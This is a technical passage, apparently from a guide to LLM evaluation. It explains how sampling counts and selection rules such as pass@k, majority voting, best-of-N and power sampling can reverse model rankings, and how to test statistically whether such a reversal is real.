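Most of the comparisons so far graded one output at a time. When an evaluator generates several outputs per question, the score also depends on how many there are and which of them count. Both choices are part of the decoding regime, and either can reverse a ranking.

### pass@k, voting and best-of-N

**pass@k** is the expected share of items on which at least one of $k$ outputs is correct. If one output solves an item with probability $p$ and the draws are independent, the item's pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. The evaluator doesn't know $p$, and putting the observed success rate into this formula gives a result that is too low on average. The standard estimator, which Chen and colleagues published with HumanEval in 2021, avoids this bias. The evaluator generates $n \ge k$ outputs, counts the $c$ correct ones, and calculates the chance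 that a random choice of $k$ of them includes a correct one:

$$\text{pass@k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Suppose 3 of 10 outputs are correct and $k = 5$. Of the 252 possible sets of five outputs, 21 contain only wrong ones, so the estimate is 91.7 percent. The simple formula with $p = 0.3$ gives 83.2 percent. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all items.

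pass@k equals the score of an **oracle**, a selector that knows the right answer and picks a correct output whenever there is one. Someone with a new question has no answer key and needs another way to choose:

- **Majority voting**, or self-consistency, returns the most common final answer.
- **Best-of-N** with a reward model returns the output that the reward model scores highest. A reward model is a separate model that someone has trained to judge responses.

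| Method | What it requires | Can a user run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle selection (pass@k) | The right answer, or a complete automatic check | Only for tasks such as formal proofs, where software can check every output |
| Majority voting | Answers that software can compare | Yes |
| Best-of-N with a reward model | A reward model suited to the task | Yes, at extra cost |

A programmer with thorough unit tests can come close to oracle selection. If the tests miss some bugs, the programmer may pick a faulty program that the benchmark's own tests would reject.

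### How the rule changes the winner

Suppose Model A always solves 60 percent of the items and never solves the rest, while Model B solves every item with probability 0.4. With one output per item, A leads 60 to 40. With more outputs, A's pass@k stays at 60 percent, while B's rises to 64 percent at k = 2 and $1 - 0.6^5$, or 92 percent, at k = 5.

Under majority voting, B's score depends on whether its wrong answers agree with each other. If they are all different, two correct outputs out of five are enough to win the vote, and B scores 71.5 percent, with a random pick when all five answers differ. If they are always the same, B needs at least three correct outputs and scores 31.7 percent.

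| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One output | 60% | 40% |
| pass@5 | 60% | 92.2% |
| Vote of five, wrong answers all different | 60% | 71.5% |
| Vote of five, wrong answers all the same | 60% | 31.7% |

More votes make these differences larger, because the winning answer becomes more likely to be the model's most probable one. B's score approaches 100 percent if every wrong answer has a probability below 0.4, and zero if any wrong answer has a probability above 0.4.

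Any method that picks one of $N$ outputs has a score of

$$\text{score} = \text{pass@N} \times s$$

where $s$ is the share of solvable items (those with at least one correct output) on which the method picks a correct one. To beat A with five outputs, a reward model would have to choose correctly on at least 65 percent of the items where B offers a correct output.

### Voting with real models

Voting usually helps because, as *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) puts it, "correct answers cluster while errors disperse". In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) compared single outputs with a consensus of eight outputs for three models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, on programming, competition mathematics and physics benchmarks. Programs rarely match word for word, so for code they measured the similarity between outputs. The consensus raised all nine scores,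 by 2.2 to 12.7 points, and left the three models in the same order on every benchmark.

Voting is less reliable when small models answer hard problems. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered small models' accuracy on most of the hard science problems tested, because the most likely answer was wrong. Agreement among a few outputs did not reliably show which problems voting would help with.

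*When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) examined votes among five sampled answers from small Qwen and Gemma models. The Qwen model gave 3.8 different answers per question on average, and the winning answer had 42 percent of the votes. In 80 to 90 percent of the cases where voting did harm, the winner had at most two votes. In 42 to 67 percent, the right answer was among the five but lost. Compressing the Qwen model's weights to 4 bits raised the number of different answers to 4.2 and cut the winner's share to 35 percent. Compressed models' scores under voting therefore depend on how much their samples still agree, as well as on how often they are right.

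A method can raise the average score while introducing many new errors. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) therefore counts "rescues", where another method corrects a wrong majority vote, separately from "regressions", where it replaces a right one with a wrong answer. An evaluator can count both in the same way when switching from single outputs to majority votes.

### Oracle selection and reward models

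Song and colleagues tested best-of-N sampling with Llama-3-8B. When an oracle picked the best output, the model outscored GPT-4-Turbo on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. It also outscored GPT-4-Turbo on GSM8K when existing reward models picked from only eight outputs. The researchers describe these results as evidence that models of around 7 billion parameters can match or beat GPT-4-Turbo, but selection by reward models still scored far below selection by the oracle.

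A user could reproduce only the GSM8K result with reward models. The oracle results measure how often at least one sample was correct, which means little on multiple-choice questions. Random guessing among four options gives a pass@8 of $1 - 0.75^8$, or 90 percent, which is higher than GPT-4-Turbo's 82.6 percent on MMLU-Redux. In both the reward-model and oracle comparisons, Llama-3-8B had several attempts and a selector, while GPT-4-Turbo had neither.

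Sampling more outputs can also make a reward model's choice worse. Suppose 1 percent of a model's outputs are wrong but get a higher reward than any correct output. The chance of drawing at least one of these is 4.9 percent with five outputs and 92 percent with 256. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that the result for a large number of outputs, $N$, depends on whether correct or incorrect responses dominate among the highest rewards. pass@k doesn't detect this problem because it never falls as $k$ rises.

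### Base models against their reinforcement-trained versions

Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code rewards a model for outputs that pass an automatic check. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* whether such training lets a model solve new problems or only solve familiar ones more often. They compared models before and after training, using the same prompt, temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and a limit of 16,384 tokens. The mathematics tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

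The trained models led at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version at $k = 128$. After training, more problems had a success rate near 100 percent, but more also had a success rate of zero. The trained model thus resembles Model A in the example, and the base model resembles Model B.

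Lucky guesses could explain part of this, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems. The base model and the trained model had each solved 25 of these problems. The base model had used valid reasoning at least once on 24 of the problems it solved, and the trained model on 23. The same pattern appeared on programming tasks, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's did not close the gap.

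In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 120 AIME problems with Qwen3-4B. They drew 512 outputs per problem from each model.

| Score | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| pass@16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| pass@64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| pass@128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| pass@256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

The trained model's lead disappears, but the 0.2-point difference is less than one problem, so this is a tie rather than a clear reversal. With Qwen3-8B, the base model finished 1.5 points ahead at $k = 256$, or about two problems. Guessing is also a bigger concern on AIME than on code, because AIME has only 1,000 possible answers and 256 random guesses would include the right one 23 percent of the time.

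The trained 4-billion-parameter model is clearly better than the base model when the answer is picked by vote. With a vote over 16 samples, the trained model scored 25.8 percent and the base model 16.7 percent, averaged over the four years of AIME that Zhang and colleagues tested. The base model's extra correct answers at large $k$ are too rare to win a vote.

### A 1-billion-parameter model against a 405-billion-parameter one

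Search uses a reward model during generation as well as at the end. The software generates several possible next steps, scores them with the reward model, and continues from the best. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared small Llama and Qwen models that used search or best-of-N with larger models that answered once.

With a budget of 512, Llama-3.2-1B scored 72.2 percent on MATH-500, compared with 71.4 percent for a single answer from Llama-3.1-405B, a difference of four problems. On AIME 2024, the small model solved 3 of 30 problems and the large one solved 7. Llama-3.2-3B beat the 405-billion-parameter model on both tests, scoring 75.6 percent on MATH-500 and solving 9 problems on AIME 2024.

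The small models' scores also depended on other models, so they measure the whole system rather than the small model alone. Llama-3.2-1B often left out the answer box that the parser needed, so Liu and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter model to extract its answers. Qwen2.5-7B scored 88.0 percent on MATH-500 with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and 91.0 percent with a 72-billion-parameter one.

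Liu and colleagues also report MATH-500 scores for ten models under the same three procedures, which allows a fairer comparison. The table gives the scores for seven of these models, in percent.

| Model | One greedy answer | Majority vote | Best method with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.0 | 39.0 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 31.6 | 47.2 | 76.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8 | 66.4 | 80.6 |
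| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.0 | 77.0 | 87.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8 | 83.6 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.4 | 87.0 | 90.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 |

A smaller model can outscore a larger one when the two use different methods. Qwen2.5-3B with voting scores slightly higher than Qwen2.5-7B with a single answer, and Qwen2.5-0.5B with a reward model outscores Llama-3.1-8B with voting by 10 points. When all models use the same method, their order hardly changes from one method to another. Voting preserves the order of all ten models. The reward-model methods reverse only two of the 45 pairs, both by 0.4 points, and produce one tie.

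The gap between models still depends heavily on how many answers are sampled and how one is picked. Qwen2.5-72B leads Qwen2.5-0.5B by 52.2 points with one answer, 40.0 with voting, and 15.4 with a reward model. Extra attempts help weak models more, but on this benchmark they rarely put a weak model ahead of a strong one that gets the same help.

Scores also depend on how the software uses the reward model. In one test with a 7-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series, picking the highest-scoring output gave 83.0 to 85.8 percent, depending on how the software combined the step scores. Adding up the rewards for each distinct answer gave 86.6 to 87.0 percent, about the same as plain voting at 86.8. With a stronger reward model, all these methods scored between 87.4 and 87.8 percent. Reports of best-of-N results should therefore include the name of the reward model and the exact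 selection rule.

### Raising a base model's score without training

Some decoding methods return one answer but use extra computation to find it. An early example is chain-of-thought decoding, which Wang and Zhou introduced in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (2024). The method tries several likely first tokens instead of only the most likely one. Some of the resulting outputs contain step-by-step reasoning even though the prompt didn't ask for it, and the model tends to assign a higher probability to the final answer in these outputs. Selecting answers by this probability raised the score of PaLM-2 Large, a Google model, from 34.8 to 63.2 percent on GSM8K, according to *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025).

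Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, introduced power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete output $y$ to a power $\alpha$ and rescales:

$$q(y) \propto p(y)^{\alpha}$$

Sampling at temperature $1/\alpha$ applies the same power to each token's probability separately, which gives different results from power sampling. Suppose an output starts with X (probability 0.6) or Y (0.4). X has three equally likely continuations, so each complete output has probability 0.2. Y has only one, with probability 0.4. At temperature 0.25, X and Y are weighted by $0.6^4$ and $0.4^4$, so the output starts with Y 16 percent of the time. Under power sampling with $\alpha = 4$, the weights are $3 \times 0.2^4$ and $0.4^4$, so it starts with Y 84 percent of the time.

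Karan and Du approximate this distribution with Markov chain Monte Carlo, the cut-and-regenerate method that researchers also use to enforce grammar constraints. Their software extends the text in blocks of 192 tokens and attempts ten such revisions after each block.

The table shows their HumanEval results, in percent. The reinforcement-trained versions had practised only on mathematics.

| Model | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement-trained |
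|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Phi-3.5-mini-instruct moves from last place under plain sampling to first under power sampling. A low temperature alone produces the same change in rank and most of each model's gain over plain sampling. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6 percent with plain sampling, 69.0 with low temperature, 74.8 with power sampling, and 78.5 with reinforcement training.

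Later tests of power sampling are less favourable. Zhang and colleagues compared it with sampling at temperature 0.6, a stronger baseline than plain sampling. On MATH-500, power sampling gained 2.4 to 3.5 points across three base models, while reinforcement training gained about 13. Power sampling gave no consistent gain on AIME. With it, Qwen3-8B scored 16.7 percent on the 2024 contest and 20.4 percent on the 2025 contest, compared with 20.0 and 23.3 percent with greedy decoding. The average share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 percent, so the method seems to work less well on long outputs.

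A much simpler intervention worked better for Qwen3-4B on AIME. When Zhang and colleagues forced every response to begin with "Alright", the word the model's reinforcement-trained version usually started with, pass@1 rose from 10.0 to 13.2 percent. Forcing "Wait" at fixed kinds of positions lowered it to 4.5 percent.

Power sampling can also make voting less accurate. In the example above, suppose X's three continuations are different routes to the right answer and Y leads to a wrong one. The right answer has probability 0.6 under plain sampling and tends to win the vote, but power sampling lowers its probability to 0.16, so it tends to lose. Yang and colleagues weighted the votes of eight ordinary outputs to imitate power sampling with $\alpha = 4$. Weighted voting scored lower than equal voting in seven of nine settings, by up to 18.5 points. In one representative setting, weighting raised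 the average probability of the right answer from 0.43 to 0.46, but its average margin over the strongest wrong answer fell from +0.13 to −0.07. With only eight long outputs, such weighting can give one output nearly all the weight, so voting over outputs actually drawn by power sampling might reduce accuracy less.

### Comparing at equal samples, tokens or cost

Two scores labeled "pass@1" can take very different amounts of computation to produce. Karan and Du estimate that power sampling generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary decoding on MATH-500. A fair comparison for one power sample is therefore a vote over about nine ordinary outputs rather than a single one. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Talwar and others in which best-of-N recovers most of power sampling's gains. Newer versions of power sampling are more efficient. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40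 times the speed, and *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) saves computation by revising the text mainly where the model is uncertain about the next token.

Equal numbers of outputs don't guarantee equal budgets either. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the base model's responses averaged 3,248 tokens and the reinforcement-trained model's averaged 6,504. The base model can therefore make twice as many attempts with the same number of tokens.

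| Budget for each model | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 128 outputs | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| About 416,000 tokens (128 outputs against 64) | 52.5% | 51.9% |
| 256 outputs | 61.6% | 61.4% |
| About 832,000 tokens (256 outputs against 128) | 61.6% | 57.1% |

The trained model leads by 4.6 points when each model generates 128 outputs. But the trained model uses about twice as many tokens per output, and the two are nearly tied when it generates only 64 outputs to match the base model's token total. At twice that token budget, the base model leads by 4.5 points. All these scores assume an oracle that picks a correct output whenever there is one, so they don't show which model does better on the same token budget when the answer is chosen by a vote among the outputs.

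A larger model needs more computation for each token, so researchers comparing models of different sizes often count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic steps, instead of tokens. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* that a small model with extra attempts could outperform one 14 times larger using the same number of FLOPs, on problems that the small model already solved some of the time.

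Liu and colleagues put the inference computation for their search with Llama-3.2-3B at $3.07 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs and that for single answers from Llama-3.1-405B at $4.25 \times 10^{17}$. A count like this should include the reward model. A 7-billion-parameter reward model that processes every token the 3-billion-parameter model generates needs about 2.3 times as much computation as the smaller model. If the $3.07 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs covered only the small model, adding the reward model would bring the total to $1.02 \times 10^{18}$, more than twice the figure for the 405B model.

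Comparing models at equal cost or equal time can change the ranking again. Suppose Model A in the earlier example costs five times as much per output as Model B. For the price of one answer from A, a user can take a vote of five from B, which scores 71.5 against A's 60 if B's wrong answers are scattered, but only 31.7 if they agree. If waiting time matters more, the comparison depends on how quickly the hardware produces outputs. *M1* (2025), which presents a reasoning model with a faster architecture than the usual transformer, plots voted accuracy on AIME 2025 against both the number of outputs and the generation time. At about half a second per output, M1 produces 32 votes in 16 seconds, and a slower model would produce fewer in that time.

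## Designing a comparison and testing whether a change of rank is real

The right way to handle decoding in a comparison depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Someone ranking models wants to know which does better on a kind of task under stated conditions. A company choosing a model for a product wants to predict how each would behave there. Someone assessing risk, such as whether a model could help an attacker break into a network, wants to find the most the model can do.

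### Matching the design to the purpose

| Purpose | Design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rank models under stated conditions | One common regime | It may suit one model better than another |
| Predict behaviour in a product | The product's own regime, often the developer's recommended settings | It compares packages of model and settings |
| Compare models at their best | Settings tuned for each model on separate items, with equal effort | The result depends on which settings the evaluator tried |
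| Find the most one model can do | A wide search over settings and numbers of outputs | The score won't predict ordinary use |
| Learn how far a ranking depends on decoding | A grid of models and regimes | It needs many runs and many statistical tests |

Tuning needs separate items because the best score in a search is partly luck. Suppose ten settings are equally good for a model, and chance moves each measured score independently with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the ten scores is then about 1.5 points too high on average. With only two settings, it is about 0.6 points too high. Trying ten settings for Model A and two for Model B thus raises A's score relative to B's by about 1 point through chance alone. Measuring the chosen settings on fresh items removes this inflation. Both models still need equal tuning effort, because a longer search is more likely to find a setting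 that really is better.

Testing every model with every decoding setting shows how the effect of a setting depends on the model. In *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation*, Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025) ranked all 354 combinations of six models and 59 decoding settings, using more than 1.8 million generated texts. They scored each text on coherence, diversity and how predictable it was to a language model. The best and worst combinations both used contrastive search, which penalises tokens that resemble the text so far. The best used it with Mistral 7B and the worst with the much older GPT2-XL.

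The winner also depended on how Garces Arias and colleagues combined the three measures. On Wikipedia prompts, a method based on pairwise wins put a Mistral combination first, while an average score put a Falcon 2 combination first. They suggest choosing the method by purpose. A ranking is enough for someone picking a model to deploy, but someone designing a new method needs to know how large the differences are. Most evaluators can manage with a much smaller grid, such as greedy decoding, the recommended settings and the settings of the intended product.

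A risk assessment should guard against scores that are too low, because they could make a dangerous model look safe. A model that loops under greedy decoding might fail a test it would pass at temperature 0.6. Pass@k is a suitable score if an attacker could check every output, for example by running an exploit to see whether it works. Otherwise, the evaluator should use a selection method the attacker could also use.

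### The case for controlling decoding

The argument for control has three premises:

1. A benchmark score depends on the decoding regime as well as the model.
2. A change of regime affects different models by different amounts.
3. The evaluator wants to learn about the models, not their settings.

If the first two premises are true, comparing A under one decoding regime with B under another mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the regime, and no standard correction, such as adding a few points to every sampled score, can separate them. Given the third premise, the evaluator should either run all models under the same regime or vary the regime in the same way for all of them.

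The evidence for the first premise is strong. How far the second premise holds varies widely, and a mismatch does little harm when each model scores about the same under either regime. The third premise is false for a company comparing finished products. Such a company should instead match the regime to each product.

**Identical settings can favour one model.** This is the most serious objection to using them. Sakai, Nohejl and colleagues (2024) report an extreme case in *Toward the Evaluation of Large Language Models Considering Score Variance*. They tested 15 models with greedy decoding and with a constraint that allowed only answers in the expected form. On JCommonsenseQA, a Japanese multiple-choice test with 1,119 questions, LLM-jp-13B-inst led under greedy decoding with 78.3 percent, and Llama-2-13B-inst came second with 38.5 percent. Under the constraint, Llama-2-13B-inst led with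 54.0 percent, while LLM-jp-13B-inst fell to 20.2 percent, about the score expected from random guessing.

A reversal of that size on so many questions can't be due to chance, but it is poor evidence about the models' common sense. The LLM-jp models also scored zero on exact answers in a reading test under the constraint, so the constraint software may not have worked properly with them. LLM-jp-13B-inst's training data included some of the benchmark's tasks, which probably raised its greedy score.

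Using the same decoding settings for every model is fair only if the settings work for all of them. Evaluators can usually detect a failure from parse rates and the share of outputs that hit the length limit. If the settings fail for one model, the evaluator can repeat the comparison with each developer's recommended settings and report both results. A ranking that is the same in both comparisons is much easier to defend.

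**Closed services often limit control over decoding.** Many commercial services don't return token probabilities, and some ignore sampling settings. According to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, the available settings differ between models, and the service uses a random seed by default. An evaluator often can't run a closed model and an open one with the same decoding settings. They can still match the prompts, parser, length limit and number of outputs, run the open model at its recommended settings, and describe the result as a comparison of services.

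For users who tune their settings, the right design is to tune each model with equal effort. This is still a controlled comparison, because the evaluator fixes the tuning effort instead of the settings. Many other users never change the defaults, and a tuned score would overestimate the performance they get.

### Why repeated runs understate the error

After choosing a design, the evaluator has to decide whether a gap between two scores could be luck. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of chance error. Prediction noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. Data noise comes from the benchmark containing these questions and not other, equally suitable ones. Write $A(x,\epsilon)$ for the model's score on question $x$ with random seed $\epsilon$. The two kinds of noise then add up to the total variance:

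$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathrm{E}_\epsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{prediction}}$$

Repeated runs with different seeds use the same questions, so an interval calculated from them measures only prediction noise. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 100 true/false questions deterministically, with Model A getting 50 right and Model B getting 52. Every run gives the same scores, so an interval based on seeds has zero width. But a different set of 100 questions would typically move a model's score by about 5 points, so B's 2-point lead is very weak evidence that it is better.

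Intervals based on seeds leave out data noise, so they are appropriate only when the evaluator cares about just the questions in the benchmark. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of fewer than 100 tasks for AI agents, for publishing such intervals. Fu and colleagues' secure-coding study also reports them.

Comparing models question by question removes much of the data noise, because models tend to find the same questions hard. Averaging several outputs per question reduces the prediction noise. Wang estimates the combined benefit on HumanEval for models that score about 50 percent:

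| Comparison on 164 problems | Standard error of the gap | Smallest gap significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one output each | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, outputs averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one output each | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, outputs averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

These figures give a rough check on the reversal that Song and colleagues found between Llama-3-8B and Yi-1.5-6B. Llama led by 10.3 points under greedy decoding, which is more than the 8 points needed for single outputs. Under sampling, it trailed by 3.9 points when scores were averaged over 128 outputs per problem, which is near the top of the 2 to 4 points needed for such averages. The reversal would therefore probably hold on similar problems, but the sampling result is less certain than the greedy one.

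Drawing more outputs per question has diminishing returns. In an example from Miller, where questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, drawing two outputs per question instead of one cuts the variance of a model's score by a third, and drawing four cuts it by half. More outputs can cut the variance by at most two thirds in this example, because the rest is data noise.

Lowering the temperature doesn't avoid this limit. If the questions in the same example are true/false, temperature 0 removes all the prediction noise but triples the data variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. Similarly, Wang found that lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 on CRUXEval, a benchmark about what short programs do, reduced prediction noise but increased data noise, and the total stayed about the same.

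Treating related questions as independent can make the standard error too small. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 when grouping them by passage. If another language model grades the answers, the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions add more error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ignoring these sources of error made standard errors 53 to 70 percent too small in two applications.

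### A test for a reversal

Let $G_1$ be A's score minus B's under regime 1, and $G_2$ the same gap under regime 2. The interaction is $G_1 - G_2$. A reversal means that $G_1$ and $G_2$ have opposite signs, so the test has to examine both gaps. A paired bootstrap, which imitates drawing new sets of items, does this as follows:

1. Run both models under both regimes on the same items. Record four scores for each item, averaging over outputs if there are several.
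2. Draw a new set of items at random from the original set, with replacement, until it has as many items as the original. Some items will appear more than once and others not at all. Keep each item's four scores together.
3. Calculate $G_1$, $G_2$ and $G_1 - G_2$ on the new set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the values for each quantity is its 95 percent interval.
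5. Conclude that the ranking reversed only if the interval for one gap is entirely above zero and the interval for the other is entirely below it.

If the items come in groups, such as questions about one passage, step 2 should draw whole groups. Several outputs for one item still count as one item, because their average, which is the item's score, already includes their remaining randomness. For a plain average over many items, Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary because a formula for the standard error gives nearly the same result.

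Suppose 500 items give these counts for one output per item:

| Regime | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Neither right | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 60 | 40 | 110 | 70% | 66% |
| 2 | 330 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 74% | 78% |

A leads by 4 points under regime 1 and trails by 4 under regime 2. Only the items on which exactly one model is right affect the gap. With $d$ for their share (here 0.20), $g$ for the gap and $N$ for the number of items, the standard error is

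$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{d - g^2}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.20 - 0.04^2}{500}} = 0.0199$$

A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or 3.9 points. The intervals therefore run from 0.1 to 7.9 points under regime 1 and from −7.9 to −0.1 under regime 2. Both exclude zero, but the data barely support a reversal. If a single item moved from "only A right" to "only B right" under regime 1, the regime 1 interval would include zero, and an exact test of the 60–40 split gives a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual 5 percent limit.

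These results support an interaction, meaning that the change of regime helped B more than A, much more strongly than they support a change of rank. The interaction is 8 points, with an interval from 2.5 to 13.5 if the two gaps vary independently from item to item. An evaluator could confidently report the interaction while describing the change of rank as likely but unproven.

A borderline result like this would often fail to repeat. If the true gaps were 4 points in each direction, both would be significant in only about 27 percent of new 500-item tests, again assuming the measured gaps vary independently. To have an 80 percent chance of finding both significant, the evaluator would need about 1,280 items. Miller similarly recommends that new benchmarks generally include at least 1,000 questions to detect differences of about 3 points.

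The secure-coding benchmark has 91 items. With that many, the interval would extend 9.2 points each way, and the evaluator could conclude very little from a 4-point gap. Averaging several programs per prompt makes that benchmark's intervals somewhat narrower.

Readers of a published table seldom have the item-level results. Wang found that on most benchmarks the standard error of the gap between two models' scores is about equal to that of one model's score, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$ for a score of $p$ on $N$ items. A score of 70 percent on 500 items gives 2.05 points, close to the 1.99 in the example. Readers can therefore treat any gap smaller than twice this standard error as uncertain. The rule applies to comparisons with one output per item.

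A small test can miss a reversal, so failing to find one is not evidence that a ranking is stable. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses two safeguards that also suit this problem. It compares two samples from the same model, where any apparent effect must be an error, and it sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as equivalent. An evaluator could decide beforehand that a 2-point change in the gap wouldn't matter, and claim stability only if the whole interval for the interaction lies within 2 points of zero.

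### Testing many pairs of models

If seven models were equally good, testing all 21 pairs at the 5 percent level would still give about one false difference on average under each regime. An evaluator who looks through all the pairs and reports the most striking reversal is likely to report one that arose by chance.

Holm's method corrects for this. The evaluator gives each pair one p-value for a reversal, which is the larger of the p-values for its two gaps. The evaluator then sorts these p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/21, or 0.0024, the next below 0.05/20, and so on. The evaluator stops at the first pair that fails. In the worked example, with a p-value of about 0.045 for each gap, the reversal would fail at the first step. With 500 items and 20 percent disagreement, a pair would need gaps of about 6 points in opposite directions to pass that step.

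Each additional pair of regimes adds 21 tests, so a large grid needs many more items or a short list of comparisons chosen in advance. The evaluator can also look for reversals on half the items and then test only the interesting ones on the other half. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for these comparisons, with paired tests, grouping of repeated outputs and corrections for multiple testing.

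### Giving both models the same random numbers

Under sampling, some of the difference between two models comes from one having luckier draws. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, remove part of this luck by giving the models the same random numbers. At each step, the software assigns every token $v$ in the vocabulary a random number $U_v$ from a Gumbel distribution and picks the token with the highest total:

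$$t = \arg\max_v\,\big[\log P(v) + U_v\big]$$

This rule chooses each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it, so each model on its own still samples normally. Coupling means both models use the same $U_v$ at the same step of the same prompt. If they assign the same probabilities, they choose the same token.

Suppose the right answer to a true/false question is "True", and Model A gives it probability 0.6 and Model B 0.7. If the models sample with separate random numbers, only A is right 18 percent of the time and only B is right 28 percent of the time. If they share random numbers, B is right whenever A is, and only B is right 10 percent of the time. The expected gap is 0.1 either way, but sharing reduces the variance of a single comparison from 0.45 to 0.09.

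The saving was smaller on a real benchmark. On the college computer science questions in MMLU, estimating the gap between Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B with the same error took 40 percent fewer samples with coupling than with separate draws. Coupling helps most when the models are similar, as when one is a compressed version of the other.

Coupling requires control of the sampler and a shared vocabulary, which excludes most closed models and most comparisons between model families. Corvelo Benz and colleagues tried merging different vocabularies, but the benefit was much smaller. Coupling reduces only prediction noise, so it can't compensate for a small benchmark. It should work well for comparing one model with itself at two temperatures, since both runs use the same vocabulary.

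Coupling can change a ranking when the score is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's output to another's. In a two-question example from Corvelo Benz and colleagues, three models answer the first question well with probabilities 0.40, 0.48 and 0.50, and the second with probabilities 1, 0.90 and 0.89.

| Model | Average accuracy | Win rate, separate random numbers | Win rate, shared random numbers |
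|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 69.0% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 69.5% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

Model 1 has the highest accuracy but the lowest win rate when the models use separate random numbers. When they share random numbers, the win rates rank the models in the same order as accuracy. More samples wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because the two win rates measure different things. In an experiment with 500 real user questions, Llama-3.1-8B and its 8-bit compressed version tied with separate random numbers, but the uncompressed model led with shared ones. Reports of win rates should therefore state whether the models shared random numbers.

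### Where evaluation software gets its decoding settings

An evaluator can choose a regime carefully and still run a different one, because evaluation tools combine settings from several places.

EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks, keeps decoding settings in a file for each task. It decodes greedily if the task file gives no settings, according to a copy of its source code on Hugging Face. The harness's *Task Configuration Reference* lists one output per item as the default.

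Evaluators can change a task's settings from the command line, but this replaces only the settings they list. For example, the GSM8K task in EleutherAI's *Your First Task* turns sampling off with `do_sample: false`. If an evaluator adds only a temperature of 0.8, sampling stays off. If the model runs in Hugging Face's model library, it then decodes greedily, according to the *Transformers documentation*.

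The source code in EleutherAI's *Entry Points* includes a warning to set `do_sample=True` for non-greedy decoding, but the example command in EleutherAI's *CLI Reference* sets temperature and top-p without it. The run's saved summary lists the command-line settings, so a greedy run could appear there with a temperature of 0.8.

Other software takes sampling settings from the model. Developers often publish their recommended settings in a file called `generation_config.json` alongside a model's weights. vLLM, a common program for running open models, loads this file by default, according to its documentation, so the same evaluation script can run two models with different top-p and top-k values. Setting `generation_config="vllm"` turns this off. An older version of vLLM did not load the file by default, according to its example *Basic With Model Default Sampling*, so upgrading vLLM could by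 itself change a benchmark score.

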